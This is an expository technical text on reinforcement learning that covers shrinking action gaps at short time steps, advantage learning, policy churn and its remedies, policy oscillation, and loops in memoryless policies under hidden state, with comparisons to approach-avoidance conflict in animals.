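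The experiments covered five simulated control tasks, with agents trained at time steps of several lengths and the discount adjusted to match. The steps ranged from 0.05 down to 0.002 for Ant, a walking robot, and from 0.01 down to 0.0005 for the pendulum. Deep Advantage Updating performed reasonably at every step length on the pendulum, Ant and a two-legged walker. DDPG got worse with shorter steps on Ant and on Half-Cheetah, a running robot, and its results on the pendulum became more erratic as training went on.

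The new method's results on Half-Cheetah also varied with the time step. Tallec and colleagues suggest that this robot can settle into very different ways of moving, such as walking on its head, which would make its value function jump.

The evidence is weakest for greedy choices from a fixed list, the kind the agent makes in the corridor. The only such task was Cartpole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, and its results were too noisy to interpret. The experiments also measured reward rather than how often the agents ranked two actions wrongly. Shorter steps can disrupt learning in other ways, for example by changing how much physical time the agent's stored experience covers.

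### When actions have random outcomes

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the probability of each total reward that might follow an action, as well as the average. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues, 2024) shows that the distributions for different actions also become indistinguishable as time steps get shorter, but more slowly than the averages do.

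In one example, an agent has two actions. The first freezes the state, and the second lets it drift at a speed of 10 while random shocks also move it. Over h seconds, the drift moves the state by 10h and the shocks scatter it by about √h, assuming their variance is 1 per second. At h = 0.0001, the drift is 0.001 and the scatter is about 0.01. The difference between the two actions' average returns shrinks in proportion to h, while the difference between their return distributions shrinks only in proportion to √h. If nothing in the task is random, both differences shrink at the same rate.

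Baird's remedy of dividing by h keeps the average difference at a constant size, but it turns a scatter of √h into one of 1/√h, which grows without limit as the step shrinks. Dividing by √h instead keeps the scatter constant, but the average difference still shrinks.

Wiltzer and colleagues define the *superiority* of an action using the full return distributions of two agents. One agent holds the action for h seconds before following its policy, and the other follows the same policy throughout. They subtract the second distribution from the first percentile by percentile, such as median from median and tenth percentile from tenth percentile. If the action is what the policy would have done anyway, every difference is zero, whereas subtracting independent random draws would suggest a difference where none exists. The average of the superiority is the familiar Q(s,a) − V(s).

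Several versions were tested in a simulated market, with price movements modelled on data for ten stocks, where an agent repeatedly decides whether to hold a financial option or exercise it. Dividing the superiority by √h gave the most consistent results. This version earned more than every competitor at all but the two lowest decision frequencies, where it came close to the best. The three methods that estimated an average difference divided by h, including Deep Advantage Updating, performed almost identically to one another and less reliably than the √h version.

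The researchers also trained agents to avoid bad outcomes, judging them by the average of their worst results. At 35 decisions per unit of time, the √h version again did better than a standard distributional method. It learned that exercising the option at the very start, for a payoff of zero, was the worse of the two actions, while the standard method had difficulty telling them apart.

An agent in this market cannot switch back and forth between actions, because exercising the option ends the episode. Deciding more often instead gives it more chances to make a mistake it cannot undo.

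### Widening the gap on purpose

Another approach is to change the learning rule to make the estimated gap larger than the true one. The usual rule, the *Bellman operator*, sets an action's value to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Bellemare and colleagues propose a *consistent Bellman operator*, which differs only when an action leaves the agent in the same state. In that case, it uses the value of repeating that action instead of the value of the best one. In their cake example, the estimated value of eating once becomes the value of eating every time, so the estimated gap grows from ε to about 1.8ε at γ = 0.9.

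This rule would change nothing in the corridor, where every action moves the agent to another cell. It helps more when time steps are short and the state grid is coarse. In the bicycle simulation, a step lasted a hundredth of a second and typically changed the angle to the goal by less than π/1000, whereas each grid cell covered an angle of π/5. The consistent operator quickly produced policies that reached the goal, while the standard operator's policies were still circling it.

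*Advantage learning*, which Bellemare and colleagues adapted from later work by Baird, doesn't require the agent to stay in the same state. It lowers each action's value by a fraction α of the amount by which that action currently trails the best one:

new Q(s,a) = usual update − α·[V(s) − Q(s,a)].

Once the values settle, the gap is 1/(1 − α) times its true size. With α = 0.9, the gap of 0.0193 at position 4 becomes 0.193. Baird's original version made 1 − α proportional to the time step, which cancels the shrinkage. An exact tie, like the one in cell 5, remains a tie because its gap is zero, and zero times any factor is still zero.

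Bellemare and colleagues prove that, if the values are stored exactly, the best achievable value in each state stays correct and inferior actions remain inferior. A neural network only approximates these values, so they also changed the update in DQN to use the rule and tested it on 60 Atari games. Advantage learning scored significantly better than the original DQN on 37 games and worse on one. A variant that favours repeating the previous action was better on 35 and worse on one. In a second set of experiments, the median improvement in score was 8.4 percent for advantage learning and 9.1 percent for the variant.

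The wider gaps may not be the only reason for these gains. In an episode of *Space Invaders*, the new rules produced larger gaps and also lower, more realistic value estimates. The ordinary update tends to overestimate values, and Bellemare and colleagues think their rules reduce this bias. Wiltzer and colleagues note that research on policy churn implicitly challenges the case for wide gaps, because frequent changes in the preferred action can help an agent explore.

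A wider estimated gap does not mean that the choice matters more. With α = 0.9, a wrong step at position 4 still costs 0.0193, although the estimates now differ by ten times as much. What the agent gains depends on the kind of error. Let g be the difference between two actions under the usual update, and D their estimated difference under advantage learning. From one round of learning to the next,

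new D = g + αD + noise.

If the noise is independent in each round, some of it averages out. With α = 0.9, the gap grows tenfold but the standard deviation of the noise in D grows only 2.3-fold, so the agent confuses the actions less often. But if the usual update always overrates "right" by enough to reverse the sign of g, that error does not average out, and advantage learning multiplies the reversed difference by ten. The policy is still wrong, and the wider gap makes its choice look more certain.

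### Can the errors shrink too?

A shrinking gap causes less trouble if the estimation errors shrink with it. Blanchet, Hao and Xu (2026), in *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions*, confirm that the differences between action values are proportional to the time step h, and prove that under certain conditions the errors can shrink at the same rate. Their algorithm first estimates how fast each action moves the state, then calculates action values from those estimates. Each action lasts only h seconds, so the effect of a speed error on the action's value is multiplied by h, just as the true difference is.

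The algorithm's *regret* is the total reward it loses over all its training episodes compared with the best policy. The regret grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of episodes, and shortening the time step does not worsen the guarantee. The proof requires an action that can vary continuously, such as a steering angle, so it does not cover a choice between only left and right.

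Cheng, Guo and Zhang (2025) also report in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State* that standard deep methods deteriorate at short time steps. Their algorithm learns Baird's difference divided by h, in a form designed for random environments, and remained stable across a range of time steps and noise levels. *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (2026) likewise defines the advantage as the rate at which the value changes when an agent briefly holds a different action.

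Deciding less often would also widen the gap, but it can make control worse. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) compared controllers that made 31 decisions per second with controllers that made about 8. The paper's own method kept most of its performance at the lower rate, while the others lost much more. When decisions are frequent, a bad decision does less damage because each action affects only a short stretch of the path. *TARC* (2025) aims to combine the benefits of both rates by letting a robot's policy choose when to issue a new action, within a budget, so that it makes rapid corrections only when the task requires them.

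## How often do trained networks change their preferred action, and does it matter?

While a network is learning, each update can change its preferred action in some states. In their paper on policy churn, Schaul and colleagues measured how often this happens and found a far higher rate than most specialists had expected.

### Measuring policy churn

The measure compares a policy before and after an update. In a state s, the policy change is

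W(s) = ½ · Σ |π_new(a|s) − π_old(a|s)|,

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a and the sum runs over all actions. If a softmax policy raises the probability of going left in cell 5 from 50 to 60 percent, W is 0.1. For a greedy policy, W can only be 0 or 1, and its average is the share of states with a flip. Schaul and colleagues averaged over states drawn from the agent's stored experience.

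During training on 15 Atari games, DoubleDQN, a refinement of DQN, changed its preferred action in about 9 percent of states per update. R2D2, a larger agent with a recurrent network, did so in about 6 percent. The agents also differ in their optimisers and in how much experience goes into each update, so the changes don't seem to depend on any of these details.

The researchers also asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes for the preferred action to change in 10 percent of states. The median guess was 1,000, and the guesses ranged from one to a million. The measured number was about one. At that rate, the preferred action in the average state changes about a million times over the ten million updates of a full DQN training run.

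The share of states in which two versions of R2D2 prefer different actions rises quickly with the number of updates between them, then levels off, generally between 20 and 60 percent. A version from 100 updates ago differs from the current one only slightly more than a version from 20 updates ago does. This is consistent with the preferred action changing repeatedly in the same subset of states.

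Churn also continues after an agent has stopped improving. Late in training on *Pong*, when DoubleDQN's play was arguably optimal, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5 percent of states. Churn seemed to die away only when the agent took no random actions during training. Low churn is not a sign of success. On *Freeway*, the two training runs that collapsed to a score of zero churned much less than the one that learned to play well.

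### How much of the churn do near-ties explain?

Suppose an update changes the difference between two estimates by a random amount with standard deviation d. If one action leads by G, it loses its lead with probability Φ(−G/d). Whether a lead is small enough to count as a near-tie therefore depends on d, which in turn depends on how the network learns. A flip rate of 9 percent could occur because the lead is about 1.3d in every state, or because 18 percent of states are almost exactly tied and flip half the time while the rest never flip.

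Near-ties can produce extreme churn even without a network. Schaul and colleagues describe a learner that stores separate value estimates for two actions. Both estimates start at almost the same low number and must rise to almost the same high number. If training updates them in turn, the one just raised is always higher, so the preferred action changes with every update.

Widening the gaps between action values with advantage learning substantially reduced churn in deep networks tested on five Atari games. Even under a single learning rule, churn correlated with the size of the gaps across games and stages of training.

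In another experiment, the researchers trained DoubleDQN normally for 50 million frames and then froze all but the last layer, which made the estimates linear functions of fixed features. Churn dropped sharply, even though at the moment of freezing this network had the same estimates, and so the same gaps, as one whose layers all stayed trainable. Narrow gaps alone were therefore not enough to sustain the churn.

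The experiments with redundant actions are harder to interpret. Allowing all 18 joystick actions in games where several have the same effect hardly changed the amount of churn. When every action was listed three times, the swaps still did not concentrate among copies of the same action. Nor did they concentrate among equivalent actions in *Pong*, where only moving up, moving down and staying still matter.

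These results make duplicate actions an unlikely cause of most churn, but ties like the one in cell 5 could still be a cause. In cell 5, left and right lead to different cells but are worth exactly the same, so a swap between them would count as a swap between non-equivalent actions. The results also suggest that the network never learned that duplicate actions were equal, in which case its estimates for them were not tied.

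The evidence from *Catch*, a small game in which a ball falls down a grid and the agent moves a paddle to meet it, is more direct. Schaul and colleagues could calculate the true action values, so they knew where the action gap was zero. Over 1,000 training runs, churn late in training was concentrated in those states, mostly while the ball was still high and the paddle had plenty of time to reach it. Flips became steadily rarer in states where the next move decided the outcome. Part of this pattern may be due to how often training visits each state, since states that are updated more often also churn more.

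Near-ties therefore explain much of where churn happens, especially once an agent plays well, but not why one update moves the estimates so far in states that were not part of that update. Schaul and colleagues attribute this to noisy training of deep networks, in which any update can affect every state. No experiment has measured how much of the 9 percent comes from narrow gaps and how much from noisy updates. Separating the two cleanly may be impossible, because a flip depends on the size of the change relative to the gap.

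### How churn can build on itself

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, distinguish *policy churn* from *value churn*, an unintended change in the value estimates for states outside the batch of data that an update trains on. If an update corrects an error δ in the value of action a in state s, the estimate for another pair (s′,a′) changes by approximately

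α · [∇Q(s′,a′) · ∇Q(s,a)] · δ,

where α is the learning rate. The gradients ∇Q describe how each estimate responds to the network's parameters, and the bracket is large when both estimates depend on the same parameters in the same way. In a table with a separate entry for each action value, the bracket is zero and there is no value churn. In a network, an update for cell 2 of the corridor can also raise both estimates in cell 4. If it raises "right" by more than "left" was ahead plus whatever "left" gained, the action in cell 4 flips.

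Value churn changes which action looks best, and so changes the policy. The new policy then affects the targets from which the network learns its values, so each update adds to the unintended changes in values and policy left by the last one. Tang and Berseth call this the *chain effect*. Churn also weakens a safeguard in PPO, a popular method that limits how much an update can change the action probabilities. PPO enforces the limit only on states in the current batch, so churn can push the probabilities past it in other states undetected.

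Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch of stored experience at each update. It adds a penalty for any change in the network's outputs on that batch since the previous update:

total loss = usual loss + λ · average of [Q_now(s,a) − Q_previous(s,a)]².

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty, and a similar term can limit changes to the policy. In *Breakout*, one of a set of simplified Atari-style games, the penalty significantly reduced both value churn and the share of greedy actions that changed. DoubleDQN also learned faster and reached higher scores across the set with the penalty.

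The gains were clearest with larger networks, which churn more. The table shows PPO's average final scores on three simulated walking robots after ten million training steps.

| Robot | PPO, standard network | PPO, four times wider | Four times wider, with CHAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,238 | 3,014 | 4,917 |
| Humanoid | 1,620 | 2,998 | 4,831 |
| Walker2d | 3,317 | 3,795 | 4,668 |

CHAIN's benefit was less consistent elsewhere. For two actor-critic methods, penalizing changes in the policy often helped, while penalizing changes in the values made little difference. In one maze task learned from a fixed dataset, the policy penalty lowered the average score from 30 to 27. CHAIN also suppresses changes in states with wide gaps between action values, where flips were unlikely, so its success doesn't show that flips between nearly tied actions were harming performance.

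Churn also helps agents explore, so reducing it might be risky. DoubleDQN normally takes a random action one percent of the time. Schaul and colleagues removed these random actions, and the agent still learned well in many games. When they also made it act with a copy of the network that changed only every 7,500 updates, performance collapsed in most games. In the corridor, churn in cell 5 would send the agent left in some episodes and right in others, so it would learn about both rewards.

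However, exploration needs much less churn than DQN produces. Refreshing the acting network only once every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit. Advantage learning, tested without random actions, performed better than the ordinary rule despite churning less. PPO also explores by drawing its actions at random.

Later work connects churn with the loss of *plasticity*, the ability to learn something new. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained agents on sequences of changing tasks and found that churn rose as the agents gradually lost plasticity. Their explanation is that gradients for different inputs become more alike, so an update intended for one input changes the outputs for many others. A version of CHAIN improved performance across 24 test environments and beat related methods in most of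 them. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* addresses the same problem by adding a fixed pathway to the network alongside the one that learns.

*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) shows how changing a policy early can make an error last. In a grid world of four connected rooms, PPO changed its policy based on poor initial estimates. The agent then avoided the regions where it could have gathered the data to correct them, and after about 80 rounds it forgot what it had learned. An alternative method, which kept the policy under evaluation fixed while a second policy collected data, found the best solution.

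The final policy may also not be the best one that training produced. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied an actor-critic method on standard control tasks. The final policy could perform much worse than the best policy reached during training, and so could the best of the policies tested at regular intervals. They recommend using separate test runs to choose between versions, with a limit on the computation used. They measured performance rather than changes in the preferred action, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from such changes.

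### Policy oscillation

An older problem, *policy oscillation*, looks similar but has a different cause. *Approximate policy iteration* alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and switching to the policy that is greedy for those estimates. This process settles on an optimal policy if the values are exact, but it can cycle between policies forever if they are approximate.

Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, give a simple example. From a starting state, going left takes the agent through B and then D, and going right takes it through C and then E. Rewards are not discounted. The approximation forces B and E to share one value estimate, and C and D to share another.

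| State | Path | True value | Shares its estimate with |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | left, first | 0 | E |
| D | left, second | 1 | C |
| C | right, first | 2 | D |
| E | right, second | 3 | B |

While the policy is to go left, the agent visits only B and D and learns their values correctly. State C shares D's estimate of 1, so going right now looks better than going left to B, which has a value of 0, and the policy switches. The agent then visits only C and E and learns that they are worth 2 and 3. But B shares E's estimate, which is now 3, so left looks better and the policy switches back, repeating the cycle endlessly.

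The oscillation arises because each policy produces accurate estimates for the path it takes and misleading ones for the other path. It does not come from a near-tie, since going right is actually worth 2 and going left is worth 0. With the rewards arranged differently, the same process settles permanently on the worse policy.

*Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains oscillation by dividing the space of possible parameters into regions, one for each greedy policy. The policy oscillates when learning keeps moving the parameters back and forth across a border between regions. The parameters can converge while the policy keeps changing, a behavior called *chattering*.

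A simple example of chattering is an agent with a single parameter θ that goes left if θ is positive and right otherwise. Suppose learning lowers θ when the agent goes left and raises it when the agent goes right. If the steps gradually shrink, learning drives θ toward zero, where the two actions tie, but θ keeps crossing zero and the action flips forever.

Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) show in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* that this mechanism can keep Q-learning from settling on the best policy. They ran a variant of DQN three times on a problem with two states and two actions, starting each run close to the best policy. One run returned to the best policy, another settled on a worse one, and the third oscillated between two worse ones. The approximation could represent the optimal values exactly, but it had only two parameters for four action values, so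 it could not fit every set of values.

Schaul and colleagues consider oscillation an unlikely cause of the churn they measured, because their networks had enough capacity to fit any policy's values reasonably well. Stronger evidence comes from their experiment in which a fixed policy generated all the data and the network learned to predict the rewards that this policy actually collected. Oscillation requires changes in the network's preferred actions to affect what it learns from. They could not do so in this experiment, yet churn stayed at a similar level.

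### When does a flip cost nothing?

An agent can change its preferred action constantly and still perform well if the alternatives are equally good. Schaul and colleagues define a policy's *null space* as the set of policies that match its value in every state, and measure its size by the largest policy change between any two members. In the corridor, the optimal policies differ only in cell 5, so the size is one ninth if the nine non-final cells count equally. Video games can have much larger null spaces because a character may be unable to steer while falling, or may reach the same place by going up then left or left then up.

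If two policies have equal value in every state, the agent can switch between them at any moment and expect the same total reward. Equal value in one state is not enough. From cell 5, "always go left" and "always go right" earn the same reward, but an agent that alternates between them at every step moves between cells 5 and 4 forever. The two policies are not in the same null space, because from cell 4 the first needs four steps and the second needs six.

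Indifference between actions is a more charitable explanation for the jitter that many trained agents show. DQN's paddle in *Breakout*, for example, moves back and forth even when the ball is far away. This looks stupid to people, partly because animals that waste energy or risk injury in this way are usually sick. But most simulated agents receive no penalty for moving, and "do nothing" is just another action that gives them no rest. If the paddle can still reach the ball in time, moving and staying have the same value, and the jitter shows only that the agent is indifferent. A more speculative argument is that jitter can even help, since an agent that tries many actions without penalty may find a reward by chance.

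The evidence from *Catch* supports indifference as an explanation, because the flips were concentrated where the choice did not matter. But those flips occurred between training updates, whereas a jittering paddle reverses within one episode. A direct test of whether indifference explains jitter would be to check whether the jitter stops as the ball approaches. The agent caught between cells 4 and 5 also incurs no penalty for moving, but each reversal delays its reward, and it would keep reversing however large that reward was.

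### Where movement has a price

The argument from indifference applies only to what the reward measures. A real robot's motors use energy and wear out, and a sudden reversal can shake a load loose or make the robot hit someone nearby. If the reward doesn't include these effects, a jittering policy can be optimal under that reward and still be a bad policy for the robot.

A small penalty for movement makes resting the better choice, but errors in the network's value estimates can hide the difference. Suppose resting is better by 0.001 and the errors in the two estimates are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The network then prefers the wrong action about 47 percent of the time, almost as often as at an exact tie. To prevent this, the penalty has to be large relative to the errors, but a penalty that large may also discourage useful movement. Another option is to make the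 policy favour its previous action, which a later section covers.

Other people may also need to predict what a system will do. A driver who sees an oncoming car swerve slightly left and right cannot tell which side it will pass on, even if both sides are equally safe for the car.

Differences between training runs can cause trouble too, even when the scores match. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated cheetah three times with a standard method. One version started with a small hop, another walked first, and the third made a medium hop and then a larger jump. If a developer changes the reward and sees new behaviour, the cause may be the new reward or just the new run. The same uncertainty affects safety tests, and users of a language model may find that an update has altered its tone or helpfulness.

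The QED method makes the policy more random wherever two value networks trained side by side disagree. It relies on a theorem about softmax policies from two runs. If both policies use a temperature of at least the largest difference between the two runs' value estimates divided by κ, then the KL divergence between the policies, a standard measure of how much their action probabilities differ, is at most 2κ.

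In the corridor, the two agents could behave alike mainly because both act almost at random. If two networks' estimates for cell 4 differ by up to 0.02 and κ is 0.1, the temperature must be at least 0.2. At that temperature and γ = 0.99, a softmax policy with accurate values would choose the better action only 52 percent of the time.

QED reduces this drawback by lowering the temperature as the value networks' estimates get closer to each other. Across 18 simulated control tasks, it reduced the divergence between runs by a factor of about 100, with little loss of performance at well-chosen settings. At the strictest settings, performance fell by roughly 5 percent with one base algorithm and by more than 10 percent with the other. Hussing and colleagues do not settle when differences between runs are worth suppressing, since many tasks have several good solutions.

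## When does a policy without memory oscillate for ever?

Once training has ended, a greedy policy can change its action only when its observation changes. The agent that shuttled between cells 4 and 5 had a fixed network, but other agents with equally narrow action gaps walked straight to a reward. The shuttling agent differed from them in where its chosen actions led on each side of the tie boundary.

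Suppose a robot moves along a straight track at speed v, and let x be its position relative to the tie boundary, negative on the left and positive on the right. At each decision it goes left or right, and the direction it chooses changes at x = 0. If it goes left on the left side and right on the right side, it moves away from the boundary and the tie is *repelling*. If it goes right on the left side and left on the right side, it moves toward the boundary and the tie is *attracting*.

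Two equally good charging points at the ends of the track produce a repelling tie if the robot prefers the nearer one. A robot one centimetre left of the middle prefers the left-hand point, and each step left strengthens that preference. Memory would not help here, because the robot's position already shows which way it chose.

At an attracting tie, the robot crosses the boundary, finds its preference reversed, and turns back, again and again. The width of the oscillation depends on how late it reacts. If it decides every h seconds and acts at once, it alternates between two points a distance vh apart. If each decision takes effect only after a delay of τ seconds, the robot overshoots on both sides. For a delay of a whole number of decision intervals, the width is

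v(h + 2τ).

A robot that moves at one metre per second and decides ten times a second swings back and forth across 10 centimetres if there is no delay, and across 30 centimetres if there is a delay of a tenth of a second. Making decisions faster narrows the oscillation but does not end it.

On an open floor the tie boundary is a line, and this classification depends only on how the robot moves across it. If both actions also move the robot forwards along the line, an attracting tie makes it zigzag, and it may still make useful progress.

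### Conflicts in animals

The social psychologist Kurt Lewin drew a similar distinction in human behaviour, which he described as the result of forces that attract a person to some things and repel them from others. *When Significant Others Turn into Ambivalent Others* (2025) recounts that Lewin sorted inner conflicts into three types: two attractions, two repulsions, or an attraction and a repulsion together.

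If the forces get stronger at close range, an agent near a tie between two attractive goals moves away from the tie, while an agent near a tie between two repellent ones moves back towards it. When an animal between two dangers moves away from one, it gets closer to the other, which drives it back. Experiments on animals and people have broadly found that a conflict between two attractive goals, like the one Buridan's donkey faces, is the easiest to resolve.

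Neal Miller studied what happens when the same place is both attractive and frightening. According to the encyclopedia entry *Miller, Neal Elgar*, he trained hungry rats to run down a short alley for food and then gave them an electric shock at the goal. On later trials the rats tended to run part of the way and stop, and they stopped further from the goal if the shock had been stronger.

Miller's 1944 explanation used two gradients. The tendencies to approach and to avoid the goal both strengthen as the animal gets nearer, but avoidance strengthens faster. Suppose that at d metres from the goal, approach has strength 10 − d and avoidance has strength 14 − 3d. At three metres approach is stronger, 7 to 5, and at one metre avoidance is stronger, 11 to 9. The two are equal at two metres, and this tie is attracting because the animal advances from further out and retreats from closer in. A stronger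 shock that raises avoidance to 18 − 3d moves the tie out to four metres. If approach had the steeper gradient, the tie would be repelling, so the animal would retreat if it started beyond the tie and run to the goal if it started closer.

*Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives* (2026), which uses this theory to model how people move in a continuous control task, notes that behaviour near the crossing point can either oscillate or settle. An animal can slow down as the two tendencies come into balance and then stop. The agent in the corridor can't settle because it has to move at every step.

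Oscillation is central to Miller's theory, but researchers seldom measured it directly. *A Corticothalamic Circuit Trades off Speed for Safety during Decision-Making* (2022) reports an experiment that recorded it. Eight thirsty mice learned to run along a track for a sugary drink, and the researchers then electrified the floor of the goal box, raising the current from day to day. Before the shocks, the mice ran straight to the goal. Afterwards they ran back and forth between the start and the end of the track. These swings are much wider than a memoryless rule with a single crossing point and a short reaction time would produce. Perhaps a mouse that starts to retreat keeps retreating for a while, which would require some form of memory.

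### How a trained agent can acquire an attracting tie

With exact values, the corridor has no attracting tie, but the faulty estimates in the earlier example created one between cells 4 and 5.

Attracting ties on a line cannot occur without repelling ones if the agent moves towards a reward when next to it. The agent then goes left at the left end of the corridor and right at the right end. From left to right along the corridor, each change from "left" to "right" is a repelling tie and each change from "right" to "left" is an attracting one. They alternate, starting and ending with a repelling tie, so there is always one more repelling tie than there are attracting ties. In the faulty example, the agent goes left in cells 1 to 3, right in cell 4, left in cell 5 and right in cells 6 to 9. The attracting tie between cells 4 and 5 has a repelling tie on each side, so a greedy agent is trapped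 only if it starts in cell 4 or 5.

An attracting tie could also arise if a target looks less valuable up close. Suppose a robot learned to fetch boxes in a bright warehouse and now works in a dim one. As it approaches a box, the robot's shadow falls on the box, the camera image becomes less like the training data, and the box's estimated value drops. The other box, still at a distance, now looks better. The robot turns round, and the same thing happens at the other box.

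This example is hypothetical, but the drop in estimated value can be very small. Let r(n) be the apparent size of a reward from n steps away. In cell 4 of the corridor, the agent turns back if r(4)γ^3 < r(6)γ^5, or equivalently if r(4) < γ^2 r(6). With γ = 0.99, a loss of 2 percent over those two steps is enough. With γ = 0.9, the loss must exceed 19 percent.

The structure is the same as in Miller's alley, although nothing in the warehouse repels the robot. An agent could perform perfectly in training and still oscillate later, because in training it met one box at a time, and a small drop in estimated value makes no difference when there is no alternative.

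### When different states look the same

The best-studied cause of endless loops is hidden state. If two states produce the same observation, a memoryless policy has to treat them alike, even if they call for opposite actions. Sutton and Barto (2018) illustrate this in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* with a corridor of three cells followed by a goal. The agent starts in the leftmost cell and receives a reward of −1 at every step, so it should reach the goal as soon as possible. The actions "left" and "right" move the agent in those directions in the first and third cells, but their effects are swapped in the middle cell. All three cells produce the same observation.

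An agent that always chooses "right" moves from the first cell to the second, then back to the first, and repeats this for ever. An agent that always chooses "left" never leaves the first cell. These are the only deterministic memoryless policies, because there is only one observation. The loop between the first two cells looks like the one at an attracting tie, but here the policy chooses the same action every time, and that action has the opposite effect in the second cell.

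A random policy does better. Let p be the probability of choosing "right". The average number of steps from the start to the goal is

(4 − 2p) / (p(1 − p)),

and it is smallest when p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

| Policy | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|
| Always "right" or always "left" | never arrives |
| "Left" 95% of the time | 82 |
| "Right" 95% of the time | 44 |
| "Right" 50% of the time | 12 |
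| "Right" 59% of the time | 11.7 |
| "Right", "left", "right" | 3 |

Sutton and Barto's greedy learner ends up with one of the two 95 percent policies if it takes a random action on a tenth of its steps. A softmax policy with tied scores would need 12 steps, which is almost the best any memoryless policy can achieve. Near-uniform action probabilities are therefore close to optimal here, although they slow the agent down badly in the corridor with two rewards. An agent that could remember its last action would need only three steps, because it could alternate.

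This problem can occur even with a perfect sensor. Parr (2024) points out in the lecture slides *Policy Search* that some deterministic policy is always optimal when the agent can use the full state, but that a random one may be better if the learner's features make different states look alike. A trained network can create the same problem if it represents two situations identically, because its policy then cannot respond to them differently.

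The loss from confusing just two states has no upper limit. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) proves this with a task that has two identical-looking states and two actions, A and B. A is correct in one state and B in the other. A correct action earns R and moves the agent to the other state, while a wrong action earns −R and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that always chooses A can earn R once and is then stuck in the state where A is wrong. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the total discounted payoffs are as follows.

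| Policy | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| Best policy that sees the state | 10 |
| A and B in turn | at least 8 |
| A or B at random, with equal probability | 0 |
| Always A, or always B | at most −8 |

Every figure is proportional to R, so the differences grow without limit as R increases. Acting at random can greatly improve a memoryless policy and still leave it far short of what an agent that saw the state could achieve. Alternating recovers most of the shortfall, but Singh and colleagues note that the agent must then keep track of time, so its policy is no longer memoryless. They conclude that learning algorithms cannot generally be expected to get only slightly worse when a little of the state is hidden.

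Random choice usually has to be weighted to work well. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) solves a family of tasks with a single observation and K actions. The best memoryless policy uses all K actions and gives higher probability to those the agent needs near the reward. A policy that just chose between nearly tied actions with equal probability would not produce this weighting.

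Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of observations grows. With 30 observations and four actions, there are about 10^18 deterministic memoryless policies. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) describes an agent that has to find a printer in a building where several places look like the same hallway. Even the best deterministic memoryless policy takes an infinite number of steps on average in this task. The survey gives the best random policy as going east with a probability of 2 − √2, the same probability as in Sutton and Barto's corridor. It also states that finding the best random policy remains NP-hard.

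The general question is also hard for policies with a little memory. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether a policy with a small, fixed amount of memory can reach a target with a probability as close to 1 as desired, so there is no fast general test unless every NP-complete problem has one. A designer can still detect a loop in a particular policy by simulating it, which is much easier than searching through all possible policies.

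These are worst-case results, and *Learning Policies with External Memory* observes that memoryless policies can perform fairly well in many tasks with hidden state. Confusing two states does no harm if the same action is best in both, as it is in cells 1 and 2 of the two-reward corridor.

Unfamiliar conditions can hide part of the state even from an agent that sees its surroundings perfectly. The thesis *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) describes an agent that moves through a branching tree without knowing which of two versions of the task it faces. It should always go left in one version and always go right in the other. A deterministic memoryless policy repeats the same path, with no record that the path has failed. At best it succeeds in one version and earns nothing in the other. An agent with memory tries one goal and then the other, and earns about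 twice as much on average when the discount factor is close to 1.

### Leaving a repelling tie with a noisy sensor

Even at a repelling tie, measurement noise can make an agent turn back. Suppose the robot on the track observes x plus an error, and that each decision brings a new error, equally likely to take any value between −e and e. The robot goes right if the observed position is positive and left if it is negative. Once it is more than e from the boundary, no error can mislead it. Closer in, the probability of going right is

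P(right) = (e + x) / 2e.

At x = 0 the robot is equally likely to go right or left. Its average velocity is v times the difference between the probabilities of going right and going left, which is vx/e. A robot halfway to the edge of the noisy zone therefore moves outwards at half its normal speed on average.

If the robot decides very often, the random steps nearly cancel and it moves at this average velocity. Its displacement then grows exponentially, as x₀·exp(vt/e), where x₀ is the starting position. It leaves the noisy zone after

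(e/v) · ln(e/|x₀|)

seconds. With e = 0.1 metres, v = 1 metre per second and x₀ = 0.001 metres, this gives 0.46 seconds. A robot with a perfect sensor would cover the same distance in 0.10 seconds. The logarithm keeps the delay short even for a robot that starts extremely close to the tie. From one thousandth of a millimetre away, the escape takes 1.15 seconds.

The formula gives an infinite time at x₀ = 0, as if the robot were Buridan's ass, because it averages out the steps. A real step has a finite length vh, so the first decision moves the robot off the boundary, and random runs of steps in the same direction carry it further. The table shows the average time to escape from an exact tie, with the same noise and speed.

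| Decisions per second | Average escape time |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 seconds |
| 100 | 0.21 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.33 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.44 seconds |

Deciding ten times as often adds only about 0.12 seconds to the average escape time. The random steps matter more than a small head start. At 1,000 decisions per second, a robot that starts one millimetre from the tie escapes after 0.33 seconds on average, no later than one that starts exactly on it. The 0.46-second figure applies only when the robot decides so often that the random steps are negligible, which here means well over 50,000 times a second.

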